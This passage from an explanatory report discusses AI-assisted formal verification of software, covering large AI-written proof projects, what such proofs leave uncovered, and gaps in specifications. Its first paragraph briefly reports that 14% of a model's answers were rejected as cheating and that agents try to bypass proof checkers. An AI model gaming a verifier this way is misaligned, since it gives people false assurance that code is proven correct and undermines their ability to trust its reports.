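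GPT-5.5 had only 90 minutes per project, and newer models would probably do better. The scoring system rejected 14% of the model's remaining answers as cheating, so a proof checker also needs protection against agents that try to bypass it.

Two projects from the autumn are much larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the work on 123 libraries, done with the verification company Theorem. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. For comparison, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, a small operating-system core, at about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Line count is a poor measure of what a proof achieves, but specialists could not have written 180 million lines by hand.

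In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had written more than three million lines of proof about the core encryption of the messaging app Signal. Both projects checked the instructions that the processor runs, so the proof would expose any mistake the compiler made in translating the source code.

Anthropic's proofs cover less than the phrase "verified library" suggests. Claude started from existing tests that feed random data to a library through a fixed series of calls, and proved that security properties hold for all possible data. But *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that each proof covers only its test's series of calls. If a test opens a file, reads it and closes it, the proof covers every possible file, but not a program that tries to read the file after closing it.

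Faults can also lie in the software underneath a proven program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attack on a file-compression program written in Lean, in which Claude helped to run the program about 105 million times on hostile input. The attack found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the supporting software that Lean programs run on. The proven code did very well, but a crash affects users the same way whichever part failed.

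The phrase "checked in Lean" does not establish what somebody proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends running a series of tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code.

### Knowing what the system should do

In experiments by Ma and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 85.0% to about 95% when it received a correct formal specification. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but most of it remained when the researchers gave the model that information separately.

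Only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote passed an audit. Most of the rest left out some of the behaviour that the task required. These omissions are similar to the missing access rules in vibe-coded applications. A proof can't correct them, because the verifier checks the code only against the requirements that the specification includes.

The 95% is also hard to reproduce in a new project, because the researchers had the developers' correct fix to refer to when they wrote their specifications. A waterworks that orders a new dosing program has no correct version to refer to.

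AI can help with some specification errors. If one rule requires a pump to run and another requires it to stop under the same conditions, an agent can prove that no program satisfies both. Ye and colleagues used this method to find mistakes that careful human review had missed. The method doesn't detect missing rules, so a specification for the chlorine pump could be free of contradictions and still not mention the low flow at night.

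Process engineers look for such gaps systematically with a hazard and operability study. For each part of a plant, they ask what would happen if there were no flow, less flow, more flow or flow in the wrong direction. Asking about less flow would lead them to the excessive chlorine dose. An agent could generate hundreds of questions like these in a few minutes. It could ask the clinic manager, for example, whether a doctor who leaves should still be able to open patients' records, which she can answer without knowing any programming.

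At the waterworks, the agent might ask how low the flow can fall. The design documents may give 400 cubic metres an hour, while the night staff know that it drops to 200 when a neighbouring factory closes for the holidays. If nobody asks the night staff, the program can meet its specification and still put too much chlorine in the water.
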